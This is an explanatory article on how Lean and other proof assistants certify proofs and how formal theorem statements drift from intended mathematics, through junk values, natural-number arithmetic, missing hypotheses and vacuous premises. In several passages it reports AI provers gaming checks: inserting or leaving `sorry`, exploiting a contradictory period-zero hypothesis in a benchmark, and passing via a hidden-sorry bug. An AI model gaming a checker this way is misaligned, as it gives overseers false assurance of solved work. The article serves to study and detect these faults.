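# Misformalized theorem statements and proof-checker loopholes in automated theorem proving

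## What a proof checker certifies

A proof assistant is software in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language so that a machine can check every step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are examples. The machine checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement is the one somebody wanted proved. The two can differ even in elementary problems. *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*, by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő, includes the fact that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number of units, using both pans of a scale, in exactly one way. (An object weighing 5 balances when the 3 and the 1 are beside it and the 9 is opposite.) Aristotle, an automated prover for Lean built by the company Harmonic, proved that such a weighing exists, and Lean accepted the proof. But the formal statement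 left out "in exactly one way", so Aristotle did not prove that the weighing is unique.

The case comes from *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), which reports the results of running Aristotle on 823 problems from the book. Aristotle returned an accepted proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem. The exact size of this gap should be treated with some caution because the figures are a developer's own, published to promote a rival pipeline. The missing uniqueness claim is less open to dispute. A formal statement is faithful if it expresses what its source meant, and a misformalization if it does not.

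### From typed text to a checked proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and its proofs rest on types, an idea from programming. A type is a kind of value. For example, 3 has the type of natural numbers, and a compiler reports an error if a program puts text where a number belongs. In Lean a proposition is also a type, and its values, called terms, are its proofs, so proving P means constructing a term of type P. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and a proof of "for all x, P(x)" is a function that takes any x and returns a proof of P(x). Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the type given by the theorem statement, as Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*.

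Lean's online textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, has an example small enough to follow all the way through. The theorem, named `test`, opens with what it takes as given, `(p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q)`. Here p and q are any two propositions, hp is a proof of p and hq is a proof of q. After a colon comes the claim, `p ∧ q ∧ p`, or "p and q and p". The proof follows the keyword `by` and has two lines:

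```
  apply And.intro hp
  exact And.intro hq hp
```

Both lines are tactics, commands that each build part of a proof. Lean first displays one goal, p ∧ (q ∧ p), with the hypotheses hp and hq available. The rule `And.intro` combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of A ∧ B. The first tactic applies this rule with hp as the proof of p, which leaves the goal q ∧ p. The second tactic proves that goal from hq and hp, leaving no goals.

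None of this typed text reaches the part of Lean that does the final checking. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of the official manual, Lean first parses the text and then elaborates it, expanding abbreviations and turning what the user typed into full formal terms in a much simpler core language. Running the tactics is part of elaboration. The command `#print test` displays the outcome, which restates the theorem and then gives this term as its proof:

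```
fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩
```

The resulting term contains no tactics. It is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a nested pair (the angle brackets abbreviate `And.intro`). This term goes to the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks each finished proof against the rules of the logic. The kernel can work out the term's type piece by piece. The inner pair joins a proof of q to a proof of p, so its type is q ∧ p. Adding hp in front makes the type p ∧ (q ∧ p), which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the term. If a faulty tactic had produced ⟨hq, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩, the type would have been q ∧ (q ∧ p) and the kernel would have rejected the term.

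Elaboration works on the statement too. In `test`, the elaborated claim is almost the same as the typed one. In research mathematics, elaboration also determines what each piece of notation means and fills in whatever the author left implicit, using definitions from every file that the current one imports. Someone who reads only the typed line assumes that elaboration produced the expected statement.

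### Axioms and sorry

A last command, `#print axioms test`, lists every axiom (a statement accepted without proof) on which the theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. For `test` the list is empty, because the term uses nothing except its own inputs and `And.intro`. Most mathematics in Lean needs some or all of three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
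- `Quot.sound`: if a relation links two elements, they become equal in the quotient by that relation. Quotients are how one can build the integers from pairs of natural numbers, with (a, b) standing for a − b.
- `Classical.choice`: from a proof that a type has at least one element, one may take an element without specifying which.

*Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) gives the axiom reports for two short theorems, both of which are clean. The commutativity of addition on the natural numbers uses no axioms. "P or not P", for an arbitrary proposition P, uses all three, because Lean derives it from choice with the help of the other two.

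A report that includes `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and continue with the rest of the file. It records the gap as an axiom, which the *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual says can "prove anything". *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) describes such a gap in a file that the AI system Aristotle wrote for the grasshopper problem, an olympiad question about ordering a grasshopper's jumps so that it avoids certain points. The file contained real proofs of several lemmas, including some about finite sums and permutations, but the proof of the main theorem consisted of `sorry`.

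Lean's editor does not show its double blue check mark for a theorem that uses `sorry` directly, but it does show the mark if the theorem relies on an earlier lemma that uses `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends reading the axiom report as well.

### A small checker and a large search

Lean's main kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, by Freer and Subramanian's count. Mathlib, the community library of definitions and theorems for Lean, held 266,437 theorems in March 2026, and the programs that search it for usable lemmas can be arbitrarily complex. The kernel stays small because the hard work happens before a term reaches it. Elaboration fills in omitted arguments and translates pattern matching and ordinary recursive definitions, which the kernel's core language lacks, into simpler primitives. The kernel then only has to check that each step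 of the finished term follows the rules.

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that anyone who wants to believe a proof can ignore bugs in the search and rely on the checker alone. It calls this design the de Bruijn criterion, a name taken from Adam Chlipala's textbook on Rocq. Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the same division, in which tactics build a term and the kernel checks its type. A bug in a tactic will then normally make a proof fail, and accepting a false theorem would require a fault somewhere else.

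The trusted base is all the code and assumptions that must be right for an accepted proof to be a real one. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which reports a computer search for infinite counterexamples in algebra, lists the Lean kernel, the official definition of the goal and the permitted axioms as its trusted base. The search heuristics, the Python code and the program that writes out the proofs are outside it. They can miss a counterexample or produce a file that Lean rejects, but they cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

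What a proof checker certifies matters more as proofs become too long for people to read. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) presents 1,945,081 lines of Lean and does not treat line-by-line human inspection as a realistic or even meaningful standard. The kernel applies the same rules to a term whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

The design also suits the training of AI provers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. If the proofs are in ordinary prose, a person or another model has to grade each one, and graders make mistakes. With formal proofs, running the kernel is enough to get an accept or reject. Epoch AI, a research group, relies on the same property to test models on open problems. It states each conjecture in Lean and asks a model to prove either the conjecture or its negation.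 Without formal proofs, such a test would be limited to problems whose answer is an object that a program can check, such as a particular graph, and most open problems don't have answers of that kind.

Training rewards a language model for producing files that the checker accepts. Freer and Subramanian warn that even a model with no aim of deceiving anyone will find workarounds that make a file compile, such as inserting `sorry`. Whoever writes the training program has to block these workarounds, because the model gains nothing by avoiding them.

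### Five steps, one of them checked

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the testing of AI provers into five steps. One of its examples, Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, shows what happens at each step.

1. **Informal problem.** For a triangle with sides a, b and c, prove that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0, and determine when equality occurs.
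2. **Formalization.** Someone translates the problem into Lean. Widely used versions of miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, include the inequality and leave out the question about equality.
3. **Prover.** An AI system receives the Lean statement and produces a proof.
4. **Kernel.** Lean checks the proof against the Lean statement.
5. **Reported result.** The harness, the program that runs the prover and decides what counts as solved, adds the problem to the score.

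The kernel checks only step 4. In this example it certifies the inequality, but the score counts the whole olympiad problem as solved. Errors can also enter before the translation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem in another benchmark, ProverBench, whose English text swaps two variables in the formula for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, so a faithful translation of the text would be a false theorem.

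The certificate also does not cover a prose proof that accompanies the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The bad proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which fails at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT silently used the right factors and returned a valid proof. Lean correctly accepted that proof, but it never checked the original argument.

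The same paper finds similar but smaller mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean lemma needs five and uses a different estimate. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that it still needs referees.

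### Honest and malicious proofs

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference mainly distinguishes between honest and malicious proof attempts. An honest attempt is meant to produce a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, and its tactics may have bugs, but it contains no code whose only purpose is to get around the system, such as a setting that switches off the kernel. A malicious attempt is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class.

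For honest work, the check marks and the axiom report are usually enough. But tactics are programs, and a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it, so a hostile file can tamper with the software that reports the result. For anything possibly malicious, the manual recommends comparator, a separate tool that tests a submission against a trusted copy of the statement. The word "malicious" makes more sense as a rule about which checks to run than as a description of a model that is only trying to make a file compile.

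One of the two kinds of failure is an invalid proof that the system accepts. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the tactic `apply?`, which looks for a library lemma that fits the goal, could leave a hidden `sorry` behind. If a certain other error occurred in the same proof, Lean dropped the theorem before it reached the kernel and displayed no error message. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed this way. More rarely, the kernel itself is at fault. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announces a fix for one such bug, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof with check marks beside it in a later release, 4.33.1.

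The other is a valid proof of the wrong statement, as with the weights. Better software does little to prevent this, just as more careful statements would not have prevented the problem with `apply?`. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) imagines a library that defines `IsPrime(p)` to mean that p is prime and greater than 3. The library can then correctly prove that every such p leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6, but a reader who assumes that `IsPrime` just means "is prime" will wrongly conclude that this holds for 2 and 3.

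A full formal statement includes every definition it depends on, so some statements take much longer to read than others. A reader can inspect the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem quickly because it needs only positive integers, addition, equality and exponentiation. Guu's theorem links the Monster, the largest sporadic finite simple group, to a function from the theory of elliptic curves. Its statement also takes up only a few lines of Lean, but those lines refer to `Vnat`, `VOA.Aut`, `MonsterGroup` and `VOA.jInvariant`, whose definitions are in two separate repositories, both too large to inspect quickly.

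## How a formal statement comes to differ from the intended one

Lean accepts this line:

```
example : 12^3 - (10^3 + 9^3) = 0 := rfl
```

In an example from Oliver Nash, Lean computes 1728 − 1729 as 0 instead of −1. Nothing in the example specifies which kind of number to use, so Lean uses natural numbers, and natural-number subtraction stops at 0. `rfl`, which proves an equation by computing both sides, can therefore prove that the difference is 0. In *junk values*, a Lean forum discussion that grew out of the example, Srinivas (2023) asked why Lean does not require a proof that the second number is no larger than the first.

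The 0 is a junk value, an arbitrary value that a library assigns to a function at inputs where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined. Junk values cause many misformalizations, and libraries use them on purpose.

### Why libraries make functions total

Ordinary division is undefined when the divisor is zero, but a Lean function from pairs of real numbers to real numbers must be total, meaning that it returns a real number for every pair, including (1, 0). Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, compares ways to handle this. Division can take a third argument, a proof that the divisor is not zero. The proof assistant PVS has a type of nonzero reals, and its users must prove that each divisor belongs to it, even when they are only stating a theorem. A "free logic" has a predicate for being defined, but x = x may fail. Or the library can set x/0 =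 0, as Isabelle/HOL and Mathlib do.

With x/0 = 0, the laws (a/b)(c/d) = ac/bd and (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z hold for all numbers, so a proof can use them without first showing that the denominators are nonzero. The law x/x = 1 still needs x ≠ 0. Sébastien Gouëzel gives a more advanced example in Voss's forum discussion *Opaque junk values for partial functions* (2023). Users can apply Mathlib's change-of-variables formula for integrals without checking that the function is integrable, because both sides are 0 if it isn't. Nash favors junk values because they let an author put off proving that an input is valid. Reid Barton disagrees in the same discussion, arguing that authors nearly always need those facts anyway and that passing them to the function would keep them available to later automation.

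Neither side thinks that x/0 = 0 makes the logic inconsistent. Paulson points out that Lean-style division is unusual but well defined, and that a theorem that does not mention division is safe even if its proof divides by zero. The risk is therefore in theorem statements that use "/", because a reader may assume it has its ordinary meaning.

### Subtraction and division

Most of the examples below come from the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues. Problem 5164 of FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems in Lean, compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Because b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N consists of 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. M is the same without the 1, so M is a proper subset of N. The Lean statement looks right:

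```
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
{x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

Lean computes `b^2 - 4 * b` before adding 5, and the subtraction stops at 0 whenever b is below 4.

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 on paper | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

In Lean, N consists of 5, 10, 17 and so on. The number 2 is in M but not in N, so the theorem is false, and N is a subset of M instead. Using integers would fix this, as would writing `b^2 + 5 - 4 * b`, where the subtraction never gives a negative result.

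Subtraction in the natural numbers can also exclude the correct answer to a problem. One olympiad problem asks for all positive integers k and n such that 7^k − 3^n divides k⁴ + n². The only solution is k = 2, n = 4, where −32 divides 32. The Lean theorem that gives this solution uses natural numbers, where 49 − 81 is 0. Since 0 does not divide 32, the theorem is false.

Natural-number division rounds down, as in the example 10 / 4 = 2 from Lean's *Natural numbers*, a page of the official documentation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this effect in a statement that 5 is the smallest n with 1/2 < n/9:

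```
IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5
```

In Lean, division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 for every n below 9. The smallest n that meets the theorem's condition is therefore 9, and the theorem is false. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of research problems stated in Lean, gives an example in which the type of the numbers depends on the answer supplied. If a problem reads `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, where the answer replaces `sorry`, both the natural number 0 and the rational number 1 are correct.

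With real numbers, the hazard is division by zero. A textbook inequality concerns sums over j from 1 to n:

(Σ aⱼbⱼ)² ≤ (Σ j·aⱼ²)(Σ bⱼ²/j)

The Lean version sums over `Fin n`, whose elements run from 0 to n − 1. For n = 1 and a₀ = b₀ = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is (0 · 1)(1/0), which equals 0 because Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the true inequality has become false. If division required a nonzero divisor, Lean would have rejected the formula and its author would have noticed the shifted index.

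### Roots, logarithms and suprema

The square root of a negative real number is 0 in Mathlib. An olympiad problem from 1962 concerns the inequality √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2, and contestants take for granted that both roots exist. Several versions of miniF2F state this explicitly:

```
(h₀ : 0 ≤ 3 - x) (h₁ : 0 ≤ x + 1)
```

Without `h₁`, x = −2 would satisfy the inequality in Lean, where √5 − √(−1) equals √5 − 0. The theorem would then be false, because its conclusion includes −1 ≤ x.

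In Mathlib, the real logarithm has the junk value 0 at 0, but its value at a negative number x is log |x|, so log(−2) equals log 2. Joseph Myers explains, in the discussion that Voss began, that Mathlib's values for several real functions outside their domains are the real parts of the corresponding complex values. With this definition, log(xy) = log x + log y holds for all nonzero x and y. Ammanamanchi and colleagues incorrectly give the junk value as 0 for every x ≤ 0. Someone who expects 0 will misread statements that take the logarithm of a negative number.

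Voss (2025), in *Documenting lean pitfalls*, collected traps from other Lean users. Floris van Doorn contributed an equation that Lean can prove:

```
⨆ (x : ℝ) (_ : x < -3), x = 0
```

In Mathlib, a true statement can look like the false claim that the supremum (least upper bound) of the real numbers below −3 is 0. The notation stands for two nested suprema, and the inner one runs over proofs of x < −3. When x is 37, for example, there are no such proofs, and Mathlib defines the supremum of an empty family of reals as 0. The outer supremum runs over all real x, so it includes these zeros and equals 0. The correct claim that the supremum is −3 would be false in this notation.

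### Zero among the positive integers

"For every positive integer n" often becomes `(n : ℕ)`, and Lean's manual starts the natural numbers at 0. Another FormalMath problem has a sequence in which the terms a_d, summed over the divisors d of n, add up to 2ⁿ for every positive n. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean hypothesis is:

```
(ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n)
```

The formal hypothesis also covers n = 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the sum is 0, but the hypothesis requires it to equal 2⁰, which is 1. No sequence can satisfy this, so the theorem is trivial to prove in Lean, even though the original problem takes some work on paper.

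A definition can also go wrong by including zero. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements within n steps of the identity is at most C·n^d, for some constants C and d. An early definition in *Formal Conjectures* required this at n = 0 too, where the count is 1 (the identity itself) but C·0^d is 0 unless d = 0. As a result, only groups with bounded growth, which are the finite ones, met the definition.

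### Definitions, brackets and quantifiers

*Formal Conjectures* also includes a question about splitting a group into more than one coset (a shifted copy of a subgroup), all of different sizes, so that each element lies in exactly one of them. The Lean statement used a library definition with a suitable name:

```
∃ (P : Partition (⊤ : Subgroup G)), ...
```

For subgroups, Mathlib's `Partition` requires the parts to generate the group, which is a weaker condition than covering it. In the cyclic group {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} under addition modulo 6, the subgroups {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} generate the whole group but together contain only four of its six elements. Because they also have different sizes, they meet the Lean condition, which makes the answer to an open question an easy "yes" for this group.

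A misplaced bracket did something similar to a question about whether the limit superior of f(n)/n is infinite, for a certain integer sequence f:

```
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)   -- wrong
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤   -- right
```

Here `⊤` is infinity. The wrong line takes the limit superior of a sequence of propositions, which Lean allows, so it means that f(n)/n is itself infinite for infinitely many n. Each f(n)/n is finite, so the answer is trivially "no".

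The order of quantifiers matters in the same way. "For every x there is a larger y" is true of the natural numbers, but "there is a y larger than every x" is false. In Lean, the order can depend on a line far from the theorem. One problem asks whether, for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph with certain properties, one of which is that it needs k colours:

```
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
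```

The file had already declared `V`, the set of vertices, so `V` was fixed before k and r. A graph that needs k colours has at least k vertices, so no finite `V` works for every k. The corrected version puts `∃ (V : Type u)` after k and r.

### Missing parts

Leaving out part of a conclusion makes a theorem easier. Besides the missing equality case from 1983, miniF2F has an olympiad problem from 1981 that defines a function f by recursion and asks for f(4, 1981). The formal goal is only a general relation:

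```
∀ y, f 4 (y + 1) = 2 ^ (f 4 y + 3) - 3
```

This is a useful step towards the answer, but a prover never has to find the number. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found other changes that made the benchmark's statements easier than the originals, such as extra assumptions and claims restricted to nonnegative reals.

If the missing part is a condition on something the theorem says exists, the result can be trivial. An algebra exercise asks for a proof that every group of order 312 has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The Lean version drops both conditions on p:

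```
∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
```

Taking p = 1 gives the subgroup that contains only the identity, and this subgroup is always normal.

A missing hypothesis has the opposite effect, because the theorem then covers more cases. CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, includes a problem to prove that 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 distinct midpoints between them. An early version of the formal statement began with `(points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ)`, which allows all 997 points to coincide. If they do, they have only one midpoint, so the theorem is false.

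But a theorem can also survive the loss of a hypothesis. ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, includes Exercise 3.8 from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook, about a linear map from a finite-dimensional space V. Its conclusion, in the syntax of Lean 3, is:

```
∃ U : submodule F V, U ⊓ L.ker = ⊥ ∧
  linear_map.range L = range (dom_restrict L U)
```

In words, some subspace U shares only the zero vector with the kernel of L (the vectors that L sends to zero), and L maps U onto its whole range. The Lean version omits the assumption of finite dimension. The theorem remains true without it, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat the omission as breaking the theorem. By the axiom of choice, every subspace has a complement, even in infinite dimensions. Let U be a complement of the kernel. Every vector v is then u + k, with u in U and k in the kernel, so L(v) = L(u). The Lean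 statement is more general than the exercise, so a proof of it also proves the exercise.

### Names that become new variables

Lean can declare some variables automatically. Lean's *Additional Conveniences*, another page of the documentation, shows that an author can write `(xs : List α)` without first declaring the type `α`. The same feature can hide a mistake. Paz (2023), in *Why does lean allow undeclared variables in hypotheses?*, had put two hypotheses in the wrong order:

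```
(nonemp : Set.Nonempty s) (s : Set ℝ) (x : ℝ) (h : x < sSup s)
```

When Lean reached the first `s`, no set with that name had been declared, so Lean created one. The next hypothesis introduced a separate set of real numbers, also called `s`. The first hypothesis therefore requires only the first set to be nonempty, and the set of real numbers may be empty. Suppose the theorem is that if x is less than the supremum of `s`, some element of `s` is larger than x. This is true for nonempty sets but false for the empty set when x = −1, because Mathlib defines the supremum of the empty set as 0.

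Paz noticed the problem only when a later proof step failed with a confusing error. Mathlib turns `autoImplicit` off by default, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks do the same with `set_option autoImplicit false`. With this setting, a mistyped or misplaced name produces an error immediately.

### When the source is wrong

The ProverBench problem with two swapped variables shows how errors can accumulate. It gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy in terms of u = y − 2x. The equation can be rearranged as (y − 2x)² − 3x² = 1, which is the Pell equation u² − 3x² = 1. Its solutions come from powers of 2 + √3 through u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For n = 1, this gives u = 2, x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides of the original equation equal 16. The benchmark's English text has x + u√3 instead of u + x√3. For n = 1, that gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, so the left side is 28 and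 the right side is 40.

Swapping the letters back would not be enough to repair the Lean version:

```
(x y : ℤ) (u : ℤ) (n : ℕ) : x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4 * x * y →
  x + u * Real.sqrt 3 = (2 + Real.sqrt 3)^n
```

The formal statement does not connect `u` to y − 2x, and it requires the equation to hold for every `n` instead of for some `n`. Even the formula that Ammanamanchi and colleagues give as correct misses some integer solutions when n is a natural number, such as x = 4, y = 1, for which u is −7. A complete list also needs both signs and negative powers.

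### Two classifications

Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify faults by the repair they need. Translation errors are "fidelity" faults, which include specification errors, repaired by adding something missing, and formalization errors, repaired by changing something wrong. Wrong types and definitions have their own subcategory, as do Lean's arithmetic conventions. Two further categories cover evaluation loopholes and maintenance problems, and a false source statement counts as a maintenance problem.

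This is useful to someone fixing a benchmark, but the categories are a poor guide to what an error does. The paper describes specification errors as making a theorem weaker and so easier, which is true of a missing conclusion but not of a missing hypothesis, as the 997 points show. The paper also applies the categories inconsistently, listing missing subgoals under formalization in its main table and under specification in its appendix.

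*Formal Conjectures* instead asks how far the formalizer is responsible, and has three levels:

- **Translation:** the informal statement is accurate and explicit, and the formal one departs from it. The `Partition` and bracket errors are of this kind, as were most of the errors that the project has fixed.
- **Underspecified:** the informal statement is accurate but leaves something unsaid. One problem takes two sets A and B of numbers up to N, each with at least N^0.49 elements, and asks whether some sum of an element of A and an element of B must be composite. Its author meant large N. The Lean version allowed N = 1, where both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, a prime.
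- **Source:** the informal statement is not what its author intended. A question about infinite graphs originally required subgraphs of a certain size to need *at most* countably many colours. A later paper dropped "at most". If every subgraph counts, the altered question is trivial, because a subgraph without edges needs one colour.

These levels better indicate who is likely to catch an error. A Lean expert can often find a translation error by comparing the formal statement with the source text. Errors at the other levels can remain even when the two match perfectly, so the reviewer needs to know the subject to find them.

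### Drift

A statement's meaning can also change after it is written. *Formal Conjectures* once defined `HasOddCoeffs`, the property that a polynomial has only odd coefficients, by requiring `∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)`. Every coefficient above a polynomial's degree is 0, which is even, so no polynomial had the property. The corrected definition checks only the coefficients up to the degree, so 1 + x + x² now has the property. The correction changed the meaning of every theorem that mentions `HasOddCoeffs`, although the text of those theorems stayed the same. Similarly, an update to a Mathlib definition can change the meaning of theorems in every project that imports it. Someone will notice if the update stops a file from compiling, but a change in meaning may go unnoticed if the file still compiles.

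Replacing one definition with another can also change what a statement means. When ProofNet came out, Mathlib had no predicate for perfect sets, which are closed sets without isolated points, so ProofNet used "closed and equal to its set of cluster points". A later version switched to Mathlib's new `Perfect`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the two definitions interchangeable on paper, though Lean requires a proof that they are equivalent. Whether they are equivalent depends on what "cluster point" means. Mathlib's `ClusterPt`, applied to a set, includes its isolated points, and in that sense every closed set equals its set of cluster points. The exercise, which splits a closed set into a perfect part and a countable part, would then be trivial, since the whole set could serve as the perfect part.

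To keep results comparable, *Formal Conjectures* releases frozen versions of its problems, each tied to a particular version of Lean and Mathlib. It never corrects a frozen version, so a misformalized statement stays in that version and the fix appears only in the next one.

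## Contradictory hypotheses and how to detect them

The FormalMath theorem about divisor sums has a hypothesis that no sequence satisfies, and that alone makes it provable. A theorem is vacuous if it is true only because its hypotheses can never hold together. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a minimal example, in which P can be any property of integers:

```
theorem broken (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : x > 0) : P x
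```

The theorem covers only integers that are both negative and positive. There are none, so no integer can make it false. A Lean proof takes two steps:

```
  exfalso
  omega
```

The first tactic replaces the goal `P x` with `False`, a proposition that has no proofs. This is legitimate because anything follows from `False`: a function defined on a type must give a result for each of the type's values, and `False` has none. The second tactic, which handles linear arithmetic on whole numbers, derives `False` from `h1` and `h2`. The kernel correctly accepts the result, even though the proof doesn't depend on `P`.

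The same conclusion follows without types. Suppose A and not-A both hold. Since A holds, so does "A or B", for any B. But not-A rules out A, so B must hold.

Hardware engineers ran into vacuity long before it came up in AI theorem proving. A chip design that never sends a request satisfies the rule "every request gets an answer". Some model checkers, which test a design against such rules by exploring its possible states, look for rules that pass only because their condition never arises. The same problem arises in program verification when no input meets a program's preconditions.

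### A word with period zero

Problem C6 on the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad is about an infinite word W in the letters a and b. The word repeats, and its minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W, and the task is to prove that at least n nonempty words are ubiquitous. An early version in CombiBench had these hypotheses about N:

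```
(hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The last line should make N the minimal period, by ruling out every smaller one. But N' can be 0, and every word has period 0, because shifting a word by zero places changes nothing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a proof in which a model exploits this. In shortened form, it is:

```
  exfalso
  exact hW' 0 (Nat.zero_lt_of_lt hN) (by simp)
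```

In Lean, "not A" is a function that turns a proof of A into a proof of `False`. Given 0 and a proof that 0 < N, `hW'` returns such a function for the claim that W has period 0. `by simp` proves that claim, and applying the function to this proof gives a proof of `False`. The proof doesn't involve ubiquitous words. CombiBench has since corrected the statement, which only needed the extra condition 0 < N'.

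### Faults that resemble vacuity

Sometimes the hypotheses can hold, but only for an object that nobody had in mind. A FormalMath problem takes positive real numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and sets aₙ₊₁ = a₁, so that a sum can wrap around. The Lean version applies the ordering to the extra term as well:

```
{n : ℕ} (a : Fin (n+1) → ℝ) (ha : StrictMono a) (han : a n = a 0)
```

A sequence of two or more terms cannot increase throughout and end where it started. Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify these two hypotheses as contradictory, but the lines they quote allow n = 0, which gives a one-term sequence that satisfies both. Nobody can derive `False` from them, so a check for contradictions would find nothing, even though the theorem has lost all its intended content.

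A conclusion can also be true regardless of the hypotheses, like the claim about a normal Sylow p-subgroup that allowed p = 1. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, screens AI translations for several such patterns. In some translations the conclusion is `True`, and in others it is only that some x exists, with no condition on x. The hardest pattern to notice is a definition that sets the problem's central concept to `True`, because the theorem itself can still look right.

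An inconsistent axiom does more damage than a contradictory hypothesis. Ammanamanchi and colleagues quote an axiom from a benchmark file:

```
axiom sol_prop {a : ℝ} (ha : -1 < a) : -1 < -a / (1 + a)
```

This axiom happens to be true, because the right-hand side equals 1/(1 + a) − 1. Without `ha`, setting a = −2 would give −1 < −2, and every later theorem in the file would become provable. `#print axioms` would still list the axiom for any theorem that used it. Contradictory hypotheses affect only their own theorem, but `#print axioms` does not list them.

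### Deriving False

The most direct test is to replace the conclusion with `False` and try to prove it from the hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues automate this with `omega` and `simp`. A successful proof shows that the hypotheses are contradictory, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that they are consistent. Their check would probably miss the original C6, where the proof depends on choosing N' = 0, because `omega` does not reason about periodic words and `simp` does not normally try particular values.

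*Prove What You Can* (2026) shows the errors that can occur without such a test. It describes a system that translates English premises into logic and decides whether a given conclusion follows. A repair step changed 378 of the system's answers, 52 of them wrongly. Z3, a solver that can determine whether many kinds of logical constraints can hold together, showed that the premises were contradictory in 41 of those 52 cases. The repair step tried to prove the conclusion before its negation, so all 41 answers became "true". Another 28 changed answers also had contradictory premises but were right by luck. On one dataset, leaving answers unchanged when the premises were contradictory would have made 96.4% of the remaining changes correct, but it would have lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points because the system would have lost 27 lucky answers.

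### Hiding the goal

Another test, described by Mei and Douglas (2026) in *Beyond LLM Judge*, takes a finished proof, replaces its goal with an opaque proposition `VacQ`, about which no facts are available, and compiles the proof again. The two-line proof of C6 would still compile, since `exfalso` works on any goal. A proof that constructs ubiquitous words would fail, because those words would not help prove `VacQ`.

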